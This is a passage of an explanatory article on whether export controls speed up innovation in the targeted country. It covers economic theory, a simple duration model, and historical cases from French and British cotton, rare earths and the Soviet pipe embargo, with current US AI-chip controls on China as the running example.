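# Export controls and induced innovation in the target country

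## What it means for a control to speed up the country it targets

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to a country or firm, or requires a license for it. Western states coordinated such rules against communist countries from 1949 to 1994, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The exporting country usually wants the target country to get the technology later or pay much more for it. But a shortage also gives people in the target country a reason to make the technology themselves or find ways to need less of it. Economists call the resulting inventions induced innovation. Enough of it could shorten the time a control works, and perhaps leave the target stronger than it would have been under free trade.

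In December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the US chip designer Nvidia, told two House committees that restrictions could give Huawei, his main Chinese rival, a protected home market in which to grow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, opposes US sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia loses sales to the controls and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

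### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a control speeds up its target may mean any of these:

- The control raises research effort in the target country.
- It raises invention there.
- It makes domestic cost fall faster than before. Domestic cost is what the target must spend to get the controlled capability without the controlled imports.
- It leaves the target better off than if it had kept importing.

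People often treat evidence for one of these as proof of the next. Research effort is the easiest to observe, since governments announce budgets and firms report their spending, but it doesn't always lead to invention. Engineers who spend five years re-creating a foreign machine have done a great deal of research and may have invented nothing. In a country with little absorptive capacity (the skills, firms and suppliers that let it turn effort into working technology), they may also fail to re-create the machine.

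More invention in the controlled field can also mean less invention elsewhere. *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, by Clancy, describes a finding by Bloom and coauthors that the share of US patent applications dealing with remote work jumped when Covid-19 arrived, but a share can rise without any increase in the total. According to *Economic Conditions for Innovation* (2020), Newell, Jaffe and Stavins found in 1999 that energy prices changed the direction of innovation for several products but not its overall rate. Some evidence points the other way. In an abstract quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, Acemoglu, Autor, Beirne and Scott find that lower birth rates go with faster growth in output per working-age adult, which they attribute to labour-saving technology developed in response to the scarcity of young workers. Redirection alone is a problem for an exporter that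 wants to deny the target a single technology, although the target loses the other work its engineers would have done.

An export control may prompt more invention in the target country without making domestic costs fall faster. Local producers' costs were probably already falling before the control, with the help of foreign tools and parts. Once those are no longer available, a burst of invention may only restore the earlier pace. Costs can also fall through practice alone, without any patentable invention.

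A control can make the cost of a domestic product fall faster and still leave it far more expensive than the import. Suppose the domestic product costs a hundred times as much as the import and its cost halves every two years. After six years it still costs more than twelve times what the import did. Hicks, the British economist with whom the theory of induced innovation begins, divided the inventions that a price change brings about into two kinds. In *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) separated those that pay only at the new prices from those that would have paid at the old prices too, had anybody known of them. Wiring together several weak chips in place of one strong one is an invention of the first kind, because a firm would drop the method once the strong chip came back on sale. Inventions of the second kind are a lasting gain, but Hicks thought them "perhaps not very common" and expected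 them to matter most where industries had long kept to conservative methods.

### Forces that speed a target up

Hicks argued that a change in relative prices is "a spur to invention", particularly invention that economises on whatever has become expensive. The economic historian Robert Allen explains the spinning jenny in the same way. The machine saved labour, so it spread rapidly in eighteenth-century Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where labour was cheap. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) gives causal evidence that a shock to the supply of an input changed the direction of invention in the British cotton industry.

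Later theory made the result conditional on how easily one input can replace another. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two opposing forces. Scarcity raises the price of what the scarce input produces, which makes it profitable to get more out of that input. But fewer people have the input, so a technology for using it has fewer customers, which encourages inventors to work with abundant inputs instead. Inventors try to get more out of the scarce input when substitutes are poor, and switch to the alternative when substitutes are good. A country short of foreign AI chips could develop software that needs fewer of them or develop a domestic chip.

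*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) gives an exact condition for scarcity to produce more technological advance overall, and not just a different kind. A technology is strongly labour-saving if improving it reduces the extra output from one more worker, and strongly labour-complementary if improving it raises that extra output. Scarce labour encourages advances in the first type and discourages advances in the second. The mathematics isn't specific to labour, so the condition also applies to imported chips. A more efficient way to train an AI model is chip-saving if the developer has a fixed goal and, after reaching it, values the next chip less. If the developer instead uses the gain to train a bigger model, the next chip may become more valuable, which would make the method chip-complementary. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost models are the popular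 example of necessity driving innovation, could fit either case.

Acemoglu also shows why a net gain is hard to achieve. Suppose firms in competitive markets already choose the technology that yields the most output after paying for the technology. A small change from that choice, whatever its cause, cannot then raise net output. For the target country to gain, something must have kept its firms from making the best choice while they were importing. A likely candidate is knowledge that spills over to firms that did not pay for it, because no single buyer will put up with a bad domestic chip for years so that the whole industry can learn to make a good one.

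A control that removes a foreign supplier gives its customers to local firms, which gain production experience by serving them. A learning curve describes how a producer's unit cost falls as its total past output grows. In its usual form, each doubling of that total cuts unit cost by the same percentage, so a producer without customers can't lower its costs this way. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the US ban, by Huang's account in an Associated Press story, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls* (2026). By the time Huang won permission to sell the H200, one of Nvidia's advanced chips, Beijing was steering buyers to domestic designs.

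Extra demand gives domestic chipmakers more production experience only if they can make more chips. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and some buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips, an analyst told Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*. When factories are this full, extra demand lengthens the wait but doesn't lower costs until new factories open.

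The target country's government can respond to controls by paying for factories. In May 2024, China launched Big Fund III, a $47 billion semiconductor fund. Mueller cites the fund in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* to argue that Washington is building the rival it fears. Only spending that Beijing would not have made anyway counts as induced by the controls, and that share is harder to determine. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, point out that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency predates the current controls and was already central to its Made in China 2025 plan.

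### Forces that slow it down

Export controls deny firms goods that they use for research. A chipmaker needs foreign machines to develop a process, and an AI developer needs chips to find out which training methods work. When the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent said that reduced access to computing could make a future generation of its Hunyuan model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," its president told investors, as Kok and colleagues report. More expensive inputs also reduce the profits that firms use to pay for research.

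Isolation from foreign inventors may do more harm than losing access to the controlled goods. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) uses patent citations to estimate how restricting cross-border flows of knowledge would affect the United States. Full autarky would cut the productivity of innovation by 48% across eleven critical technologies combined, and by more than half in artificial intelligence. No control on a list of goods comes near full autarky. The estimate also covers only paths from science to invention already in the citation record, so it leaves out any new domestic paths that isolation might prompt, and the dispute is about whether such paths would emerge. It still indicates how large the loss could be, even for the country with the most science of its own.

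Trade in goods also spreads knowledge. *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory in which producers learn from what a country buys and sells. Exporting more to a country can improve the quality of that learning and, in turn, the country's technology. A control that stops exports also stops the learning that comes from them.

Acemoglu set the price effect against a second force, the size of the market. If a country loses imported chips, it also loses many of the data centres and software firms that would have bought complementary inventions. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Technical Change*, study American farming between 1910 and 1950, when electricity reached the countryside, and show in a model that making an input more abundant leads to innovation in the products that use it heavily. The same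 argument in reverse suggests that inventors in a country under export controls will leave the products that depend most on the missing input.

Protection from foreign rivals also has drawbacks. In the model of *Innovation and Trade Policy in a Globalized World*, tariffs improve domestic welfare only over a very short horizon, and only if the other country does not retaliate. Over longer horizons they cause large losses. A foreign embargo differs from a tariff but protects the same domestic producers from the same competition. However, the finding concerns the welfare of the whole economy, and a government that wants one strategic industry may accept the loss. It will also have to accept much duplicated effort, since several domestic firms may each develop a replacement for a product that a foreign firm finished years earlier.

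### Leakage

Controls rarely stop everything. Leakage is the supply of controlled goods that still reaches the target through exemptions, third countries, rental or smuggling, and for AI chips it is large. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up there draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Rental has been legal and probably matters as much. One analyst estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms.

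Leakage weakens the denial, and it also weakens the incentive to develop a domestic substitute because it limits what that substitute can earn. Chinese developers pay about double the market price for smuggled leading-edge chips, according to Girishankar and Borman. A domestic chip that costs three times the market price for the same work will then find few buyers among those who can get the smuggled one. So a leaky control may induce little innovation because it induced little scarcity, which makes it poor evidence that tight controls do not backfire.

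The American rules of November 2026 closed part of the gap by forbidding data centres outside the United States to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power without a licence from Washington. Before the rules took effect, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that Chinese firms' overseas capacity would grow from the equivalent of about one million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Analysts who spoke to Kok and colleagues expect the closure to slow Chinese model development in the near term and to make home-grown chips a priority rather than a back-up plan. These forecasts were made within days of the change, but they imply that denying China more computing power also strengthens its incentive to develop its own chips.

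The effect of leaks on the target country's chip industry depends on whether they let in smuggled chips that compete with its products or chipmaking machines that help produce them. Macchiavelli recalls in *Back & Forth 5* that the Dutch company ASML, the most advanced maker of the lithography tools that print circuits on silicon, sold machines to China until Washington persuaded the Dutch government to stop it. The target's government can also stop leaks itself to help its own producers. In November 2026, Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200 chips to enter from Hong Kong.

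### How long a control lasts

The life of a control is the time from its start until the target country can have the capability at a cost it will pay. A small model shows how the forces above trade off. Let domestic cost start at C and fall at a continuous rate of g a year, so that after t years it stands at C·e^(−gt). The control stops working when cost reaches B, the most that the target will pay. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the life T:

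T = ln(C/B) / g

The control itself changes both numbers. It multiplies the starting cost by k, because local producers lose foreign inputs, and it adds d to the yearly rate of decline:

T = ln(kC/B) / (g + d)

Here d is a net figure. It rises when inventors redirect their work, factories gain practice and the state provides money. It falls, possibly below zero, when the country is isolated and loses markets.

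Suppose a capability costs a hundred times what the target will pay, so C/B = 100, and g = 0.25, so the cost falls by about 22% a year. If the target doesn't respond, the control lasts 4.61/0.25, or 18.4 years. If the control raises g by d = 0.10 and does nothing else, it lasts 13.2 years. If it also doubles the starting cost, it lasts 15.1 years. For a producer whose cost falls by a fifth with each doubling of total past output, a d of 0.10 means growing that total about 2.7-fold every year instead of doubling it.

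The extra rate that exactly cancels a jump in starting cost is d = g·ln(k)/ln(C/B). In the example, a d of about 0.038 cancels the doubling, because a small change in the rate compounds over nearly two decades while the doubling happens once. If the target is already close, with C/B at 4, the required d rises to 0.125, half the original rate. On the arithmetic alone, a control backfires most easily against a country that is far behind, but such a country is also the least likely to have the absorptive capacity for a large d. If the effect of isolation dominates, so that d is −0.05, and the starting cost still doubles, the control lasts 26.5 years.

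A control that speeds up domestic innovation still delays the target's access to the capability. Under free sale the target has the capability from the first day, so a control that lasts 13.2 years denies it for 13.2 years. The control loses five years only relative to one that provokes no reaction, which no government can impose. The exporter does give up the chance to impose the control later. If it had sold freely for those 13.2 years, while domestic cost fell at the old rate, it could then have imposed the control and denied the capability for up to 5.3 years.

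The crossover date is when the target moves ahead of its counterfactual, meaning where it would have been without the control. Measured by domestic cost alone, this happens after ln(k)/d years, or 6.9 years in the example with the doubled cost and a d of 0.10. From then on, the local industry's costs are lower than they would have been, although the capability itself stays out of reach for another eight years.

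But without the control the target would have been importing, and import prices fall too. Suppose the import costs B at the start and its price falls at a rate of 0.20 a year. Domestic producers under the control then take about 35 years to catch up with the import, and they never catch up if its price falls at a rate of 0.35 a year or more. Foreign suppliers in this field do keep improving. Feith (2026) told the Senate that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

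The model's weakness is that once a control is in force, we can observe only the sum of g and d. The rate without the control has to be estimated from a similar country, a similar product, or the trend before the control. Girishankar and Borman accuse people who warn that controls backfire of ignoring this problem. Macchiavelli, who gives such a warning, concedes that there is little to no empirical evidence on the size of the effect.

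*Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) models how a leading country would set policy if it took its rival's research into account. If the leader can commit to a path of export taxes, it makes its goods expensive now and relatively cheaper later. Foreign inventors then do less research because they expect cheaper imports to reduce their profits. By the same reasoning, they can expect a good return under an embargo that everybody thinks will last. A leader that cannot commit will be tempted to raise the tax again each year, so it has to subsidise its own innovation instead.

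In their main analysis, Bai and colleagues assume that the rival government stays passive, which leaves out the state money behind much of China's response. They report that the mechanism still operates if the rival retaliates, but that retaliation leaves both countries worse off. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, includes a risk of Chinese retaliation that grows as the control tightens. In that model, the best policy for a government that values its technological lead is somewhere between free trade and a full ban.

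## Three trade cut-offs with measured effects: French cotton, British cotton and rare earths

Economists can best estimate what would have happened without a cut-off when it affects some regions or industries much more than others. They use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that was less affected or unaffected. They have used it to estimate the effects of two nineteenth-century wars that disrupted the cotton trade and of China's 2010 restrictions on rare earths. Only the rare-earth shortage began with an export control, although Britain had an export control in force throughout the disruption to French cotton.

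### French cotton spinning, 1803–1815

British inventors mechanised cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, and France fell behind. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain had 18,000. Until 1843 Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of engineers and skilled workers. French agents obtained machines and blueprints despite the ban, and the French state paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders. But French workers had little practice with the machines, and mill owners complained that they could not compete with British yarn.

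The Napoleonic Wars made British yarn much harder to get in northern France than in the south. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, uses that difference to measure how protection affected French spinners. Napoleon could not blockade British ports, so in 1806 he closed the Continent's ports to British goods. His troops enforced the ban well on the French coast and, in most years, along the North Sea. In the south, British merchants smuggled goods through Gibraltar and Malta, and a Spanish revolt in 1808 opened the whole Iberian peninsula to them. Yarn for northern France, which had come by a short sea crossing, now took a much longer route through Spain or over the Empire's eastern border. Routes to the south of France changed much less.

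Juhász (2015), a longer working-paper version, reconstructs these routes from ship movements in the newspaper Lloyd's List. It counts a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land, because sea transport was cheaper. On that measure the average French department (an administrative district) went from 379 kilometres from London to 1,055. The main equation covers 88 departments in 1803 and 1812:

S_it = α_i + δ_t + γ·ln D_it

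S is the number of mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants in department i and year t, and D is the effective distance to London. The term α_i captures permanent differences between departments, and δ_t captures changes common to all of them. The estimate of γ is about 33, so a department whose effective distance tripled gained about 13 more spindles per thousand inhabitants than one whose distance doubled. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the shock added about as many spindles as the average department had in 1812.

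Juhász found no similar pattern in wool spinning or leather, which traded less with Britain and had no new technology to adopt. In the better-shielded departments, new firms opened and installed the kinds of machine already in use. These departments did not move to newer types or use more machinery per worker. The blockade sped up adoption, but the study contains no evidence that it led to invention.

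The estimate cannot measure the blockade's effect on France as a whole. Spindles in the Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, but δ_t absorbs all nationwide growth, including any that would have occurred in peacetime. Part of the gap between regions comes from decline in the south, where demand collapsed and some modern mills went bankrupt.

The north kept its lead after the wars. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Total French capacity grew roughly threefold by 1840 and fivefold by 1887, so the shielded regions kept about the same share. They also had higher industrial output per head up to the second half of the century, but not later. This long-run evidence is weaker than the wartime evidence. In the smaller post-war sample, the change in distance is a rather weak predictor of 1812 capacity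 by the usual statistical rule of thumb. France and Britain also put up trade barriers after the war, so French spinners never had to compete with British yarn at home under free trade. Export growth partly offsets this concern, because France had been a net importer of cotton goods before the wars, and by 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports.

Britain's ban on machinery exports applied to every French department alike, so comparing departments cannot measure its effect. But the order of events suggests that the ban alone did little to induce mechanised spinning. Few French entrepreneurs took it up while British yarn kept arriving, and many did once the yarn became expensive. If the same holds for chips, a control that stops chipmaking machines but lets finished chips through should induce less domestic production than one that stops both.

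### British cotton spinning, 1861–1865

The American South supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton in 1860. During the Civil War the Union navy blockaded southern ports, and the Confederate government held back cotton, hoping to force Britain to intervene. British textile output fell by as much as half. Mills turned to India, whose share of cotton imports rose from 17% in 1860 to 74% in 1862. Indian cotton was dirty and had short fibres. Its small seeds clung so tightly that American saw gins, which remove the seeds, tended to cut up the fibres.

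Hanlon sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 types of technology for preparing and spinning cotton. Three types dealt with the main difficulties of Indian cotton: gins, carding machines that remove dirt, and machines that open and clean compressed cotton. Patents in these three roughly tripled during the war relative to the other 19. Their share rose from around 5% before the war to a peak of more than 15% in 1863, then fell to 6% by 1867.

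Because only three types were affected, the result could be due to chance. Hanlon therefore repeated the estimate for all 1,540 possible groups of three types, and practically none showed so large an effect. A much more conservative test still gives a p-value just under 0.05. Patents whose owners paid to renew them increased at least as much, although that result is not statistically significant under the conservative test. Total patents for preparation and spinning also rose, while those for weaving and other fields did not, so the boom was more than a shift among types of spinning patents.

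The order books of Dobson & Barlow, a machine maker in Bolton, show how quickly inventions reached the mills. The firm had sold no gins before the war, then went through four gin designs in four years. It also received 53 orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines already in use. Inventors had some reason to expect lasting demand, because many people in Britain thought the South would never grow as much cotton without slavery.

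Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as an input normally does when it becomes more abundant. But its relative price began to recover in October 1862. The ratio of the two prices returned to its pre-war level in 1863 and stayed there or higher into the early 1870s, although the supply of Indian cotton had grown enormously relative to American. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American, but their relative prices mostly stayed low, and their harvests were too small to interest inventors. Hanlon concludes that the new machines raised demand for Indian cotton enough to cancel the effect of the extra supply.

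In the theory of directed technical change, that can happen only if mills switch readily between the two cottons, with an elasticity of substitution (how strongly relative use responds to relative price) above 2. The economist Douglas Irwin had earlier estimated it at 1.96, while Hanlon's own estimates are above 5.5 but imprecise. The price also began to recover before gin patents peaked, so the explanation holds only if traders anticipated some of the machines. Hanlon also concedes that machine makers may have improved through practice once orders for the new equipment came in.

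### Rare earths, 2010–2015

Rare earths are 17 elements that manufacturers use, often in tiny quantities, in magnets, catalysts, batteries and electronics. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, and in September it stopped shipments during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the element. China removed the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

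New supply came slowly. The mining company Lynas began processing rare earths in Malaysia in 2013, but the Malaysian government had approved the plant in 2007. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, shut when its owner went bankrupt, and resumed work in 2018 with a Chinese mining company as a minority shareholder. Companies that used rare earths reacted faster. Toyota, Hitachi, Philips and others announced as early as 2010 that they were working on products that used less of them or none. The Korean firm Daesung Electric patented a position sensor that needs no rare-earth magnet, citing the "recent increase of the rare earth price" in its application.

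In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025, revised March 2026), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues measure the response across the 50 largest economies. They collected about 30,000 rare-earth patents and used a language model to pick out those that improve the use of the elements or replace them. They rated each manufacturing industry's exposure by how much of each element it needs and how hard that element is to replace. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. In China, where supply remained plentiful, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

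Exports also grew faster in more exposed industries outside China, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure, relative to other industries and to the years before 2010. The effect was largest in Japan, and the estimate for the United States alone was small and statistically insignificant. Productivity in exposed industries also grew relatively faster outside China and relatively slower inside it.

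Electric cars and wind turbines, which need rare-earth magnets, also boomed after 2010, and this could explain some of the rise in patents. Alfaro and colleagues control for each industry's total patents, subsidies and foreign demand. They also point out that the surge in patents faded after 2015, when China lifted the quotas, whereas a green boom would have continued. Their classification of patents is more doubtful. One of their examples covers golf-ball rubber made with a neodymium catalyst, which uses a rare earth without obviously saving any. The estimates also compare industries with one another, so exposed industries could have gained relative to the rest even if the restrictions hurt them all.

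### What happened to costs

French spinners built capacity long before their yarn became cheap. In the northern department of Eure, coarse machine-spun yarn cost two to three times as much during the blockade as it had in London beforehand. Expensive raw cotton was part of the reason, and inexperience probably was too. In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020) find that productivity in French mills was at first low and very uneven, because owners had to learn how to lay out and run a factory by trial and error. Productivity grew fast over the following decades as knowledge spread, the worst mills disappeared and new ones copied better methods. In the 2015 version of the blockade study, Juhász also found higher output per worker in 1840 where the blockade had created more spindles, but the abstract of the published article omits this result.

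In Britain, the new machines reduced waste. Hanlon infers from the jump in waste as mills switched suppliers that they lost about 22% of Indian cotton by weight in 1862, against 9.6% of other cotton. By 1866–1868 the loss on Indian cotton had fallen by a fifth to a third, to between 15.5% and 17.9%, but was still well above the loss on American cotton. Three years of intense invention did not end the shortage. All varieties of cotton stayed expensive through 1865, and production recovered almost immediately once the war ended.

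For rare earths, Alfaro and colleagues estimate the cost to whole economies with a model of world trade. They treat the restrictions as a tax that made foreign buyers pay three times the Chinese price, and compare a world in which technology adapts with one in which it cannot:

| Region | Change in consumption, technology fixed | Change in consumption, technology adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% |
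| Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% |
| United States | −0.039% | −0.009% |
| China | +0.120% | +0.030% |

Innovation removes about three quarters of the foreign loss and the same share of China's gain. But every region that China restricted is still slightly worse off than it would have been with free supply. The paper says such policies can backfire, meaning that the exposed industries may expand relative to others. The abstract of another version makes the stronger claim that technological adjustment offsets the losses. The model takes the strength of innovation from the patent estimates, so the problems with those estimates also affect its results.

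Innovation did not end foreign dependence on Chinese rare earths either. China still does about 90% of the world's rare-earth processing. In April 2025 it restricted exports of six rare earths and of rare-earth magnets in response to new US tariffs. Although foreign companies had more ways to use less of these materials after the 2010 episode, Beijing evidently still thought that withholding them would hurt.

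### Known machines and advanced users

None of these cut-offs required anyone to re-create a frontier technology. The French copied cheap machines that were already proven in Britain. An early jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages. A country without access to the best chipmaking equipment has to develop machines that very few firms anywhere can build, and an entrepreneur with modest savings can't start such a project.

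British mills and users of rare earths lost a material but kept their tools, engineers and foreign customers. Textile inventions made up more than 11% of all British patents in the period Hanlon studied, and the companies looking for ways around rare earths included some of the world's leading manufacturers. Such firms have most of the absorptive capacity that a target of technology controls may lack. Rare earths are also a tiny share of the cost of most products, so a firm could keep producing even when rare earth prices were very high, while its engineers looked for an alternative. AI developers spend far too much on chips to keep operating through a similar price increase.

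France is the closest parallel because it was behind and short of know-how. In an interview for the American Economic Association, *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász said that the case for temporary protection only really works for countries that are not at the technology frontier, which describes most targets of export controls. She also cautioned against applying her results today, because multinational firms now move technology and people around the world much more easily, and a country may catch up without protection. Export controls are meant to stop that movement. A fully effective control would protect the target's home market, as northern France's was protected, but would also cut off foreign engineers and machines like the British ones that helped French spinners to start.

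## The Soviet Union: pipelines and computers under Western embargo

Western governments withheld technology from the Soviet Union for more than 40 years, and Soviet planners could order whole industries to replace what was missing. If scarcity were enough to create capability, it should have done so there. The country responded differently to the two best-known embargoes. Soviet mills began making large steel pipe after NATO cut off the supply, though the country went back to foreign pipe once it could. When the West restricted computers and chips, Soviet engineers copied Western designs.

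### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, brought together the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. From 1949 their officials met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that no member should sell to communist countries. The lists included computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. No treaty bound the members, some of whom wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade, so each government had to enforce the lists itself.

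*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, judges that the system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the embargo was narrow. In the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. One exception allowed a US company, Bryant Grinder, to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by selling computer-controlled milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had turned the Soviets down until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

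US officials gradually came to worry more about manufacturing know-how than about finished products. The Bucy Report of 1976, on which the Defense Department based a new list of critical technologies, argued that even ordinary commercial computers deserved control, because using them would raise Soviet "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. On this view, people would learn from the machines they could buy, which is almost the reverse of the idea that denial speeds up a country's technological development.

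### The 1962 pipe embargo

Oil discoveries between the Volga and the Urals made the Soviet Union a large oil exporter by the late 1950s. In December 1959 it agreed with four allies to build Druzhba, a pipeline of more than 5,000 kilometres, to carry the oil to Central Europe. The Soviet section needed pipe 1,020 mm (40 inches) in diameter, which Soviet mills did not yet make in any quantity. According to TIME's *The Allies*, the Soviet pipeline programme required 2.5 million tons of pipe, and the Soviet Union sought 40% of it from Western makers, mostly in West Germany and Italy.

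In 1961 the United States proposed that NATO ban sales of steel pipe to the Soviet Union. *What's in a pipe?*, a history of the dispute, describes strong British opposition, a lukewarm response from several other members, and disagreement over whether steel pipe was a strategic good. NATO adopted the embargo in November 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis. West Germany then cancelled a Soviet order worth $20 million. TIME reported that rebels in the West German parliament had enough votes to reverse the decision. The cancellation survived because the government's deputies walked out, leaving too few members for a valid vote. Britain did not consider itself bound by NATO's decision, and Italy and neutral Sweden kept delivering pipe. The CIA's *New Rumanian Capacity May Be Alleviating the Soviet Deficit* (1963) pointed to another source inside the Soviet bloc.

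The Soviet Union seemed to respond within four months. On 5 March 1963 a plant at Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, made its first 1,020 mm pipe. The Russian geographer Zamyatina (2022) writes in *The Saga of Large-Diameter Pipes* that the pipe bore the words "Truba tebe, Adenauer!", a pun aimed at the West German chancellor that means both "a pipe for you" and "you're finished".

But a pipe mill takes longer than four months to plan and build. *Modernization of the USSR Pipe Industry in the 1950s* (Zapariy and Zaitseva, 2025) uses party archives to show that the leadership had been trying to expand production since December 1954. In April 1958 officials forecast that, without new capacity, output of large pipe would fall short of need by 18% in 1959 and by 56% in 1965. In October 1958, four years before the embargo, the party's Presidium approved buying 360,000 tons of 1,020 mm pipe from abroad,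 as well as equipment for two workshops that could each weld at least 500,000 tons of that size a year. So the Soviet Union already intended to make this pipe, using foreign machinery. The embargo may have sped up the Chelyabinsk mill, but it also gave the planners a reason to accept a cruder process.

The Druzhba oil pipeline opened in full in September 1964 instead of 1963. NATO's *The Druzhba or "Friendship Pipeline"*, a committee paper from the early 1970s, attributes the delay to the embargo, and NATO's French text puts it at one year. The embargo probably explains only part of that delay. The *1964 Impact of Oil Exports from Soviet Bloc Supplement* (1964) attributes the Soviets' missed targets for oil pipelines both to the Western restrictions and to Moscow's decision to give gas pipelines priority. Pipe was also scarce before the embargo. A CIA report of the early 1960s, written while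 West German pipe was apparently still arriving, noted that a pipe shortage had delayed the start of work on a gas pipeline from Central Asia to Chelyabinsk.

### The quality and cost of Soviet pipe

A pipe 1,020 mm across has a circumference of 3.2 metres, but Soviet rolling mills could make steel sheet only about half that wide. The Chelyabinsk engineers therefore bent two 1.6-metre-wide sheets into half-cylinders and welded them together. This was the kind of invention that Hicks expected to be profitable only under the new conditions, since a mill with wide sheet needs just one weld. *Soviet Energy Technologies*, a study of the industry up to the late 1970s, notes complaints that the second weld made quality less consistent.

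The Chelyabinsk pipe proved unsuitable for the far north, where the largest gas fields lay. Most of it went into a line from Central Asia to central Russia. In 1965 the government ordered a second plant, at Volzhsky. The plant welded its first 1,020 mm pipe in 1969, but from poor steel. The supplier coiled each 240-metre strip while it was still hot, and nobody could check the metal inside the coil once it had cooled. In 1974 a third plant, at Khartsyzsk in Ukraine, began to make pipe of up to 1,420 mm, the size the Siberian gas lines needed. Zamyatina reports that the quality was again generally too low for northern conditions.

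By then the country was importing more than ever. In February 1970 West Germany agreed to supply pipe on credit in return for future gas, and other West European countries made similar deals. *Soviet Energy Technologies* puts imports as equal to 58% of the weight of all pipe of 1,020 mm and above in new Soviet oil and gas lines for 1961–1975, and 66% for 1971–1975. The true shares were probably somewhat lower, because the figures for domestic output imply that the country had more pipe than it laid. Still, dependence on imports grew in the decade after Soviet mills learned to make the size of pipe that NATO had tried to deny the country. Soviet pipe seems to have been inadequate for pressures above 55 atmospheres, so the newer lines, which ran at 75, relied mainly on foreign pipe.

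At official Soviet prices, imported large pipe cost about 15% more per ton than domestic pipe. The large pipe that the Soviet Union imported between 1961 and 1975 cost about $3.09 billion, and the same weight of Soviet pipe would have cost about 2.01 billion roubles. Imports therefore cost about $1.54 for each rouble of domestic pipe they replaced, while a rouble's worth of Soviet exports earned about $1.34 on average. Soviet planners set domestic prices, so those prices are a poor guide to real cost. Comparing by weight also favours the weaker Soviet pipe, which carried less gas per ton.

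Imported equipment saved the Soviet Union time more than money. *Soviet Energy Technologies* estimates that relying on domestic equipment would have delayed the gas network by at least a year. A one-year delay would have meant losing about 20 billion cubic metres of gas, worth some $750 million at mid-1970s export prices.

The domestic industry improved, and by the early 1980s the Soviet Union could make nearly all the pipe and equipment it needed for crude-oil pipelines, according to the CIA's *The USSR's Crude Oil Pipeline Network*. But without Western pipelayers, bulldozers, valves and insulation, construction took longer, and the finished lines were less efficient and wore out sooner. Pipe for northern gas was harder to make. Zamyatina finds that attempts kept falling short until the mid-2000s, whether or not sanctions were in force.

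She has no doubt that sanctions encouraged attempts at domestic production, but she suspects that the attempts failed because the defence industry had first claim on the best materials and equipment. The gas industry could get workers, bonuses and imported pipe, but it could not get Soviet metallurgy rebuilt, which good pipe required. Western lenders would finance imported pipe, since the orders kept West German steelworkers employed, but they would probably not have financed a modern Soviet mill to replace the imports.

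### Compressors and the sanctions of 1981–82

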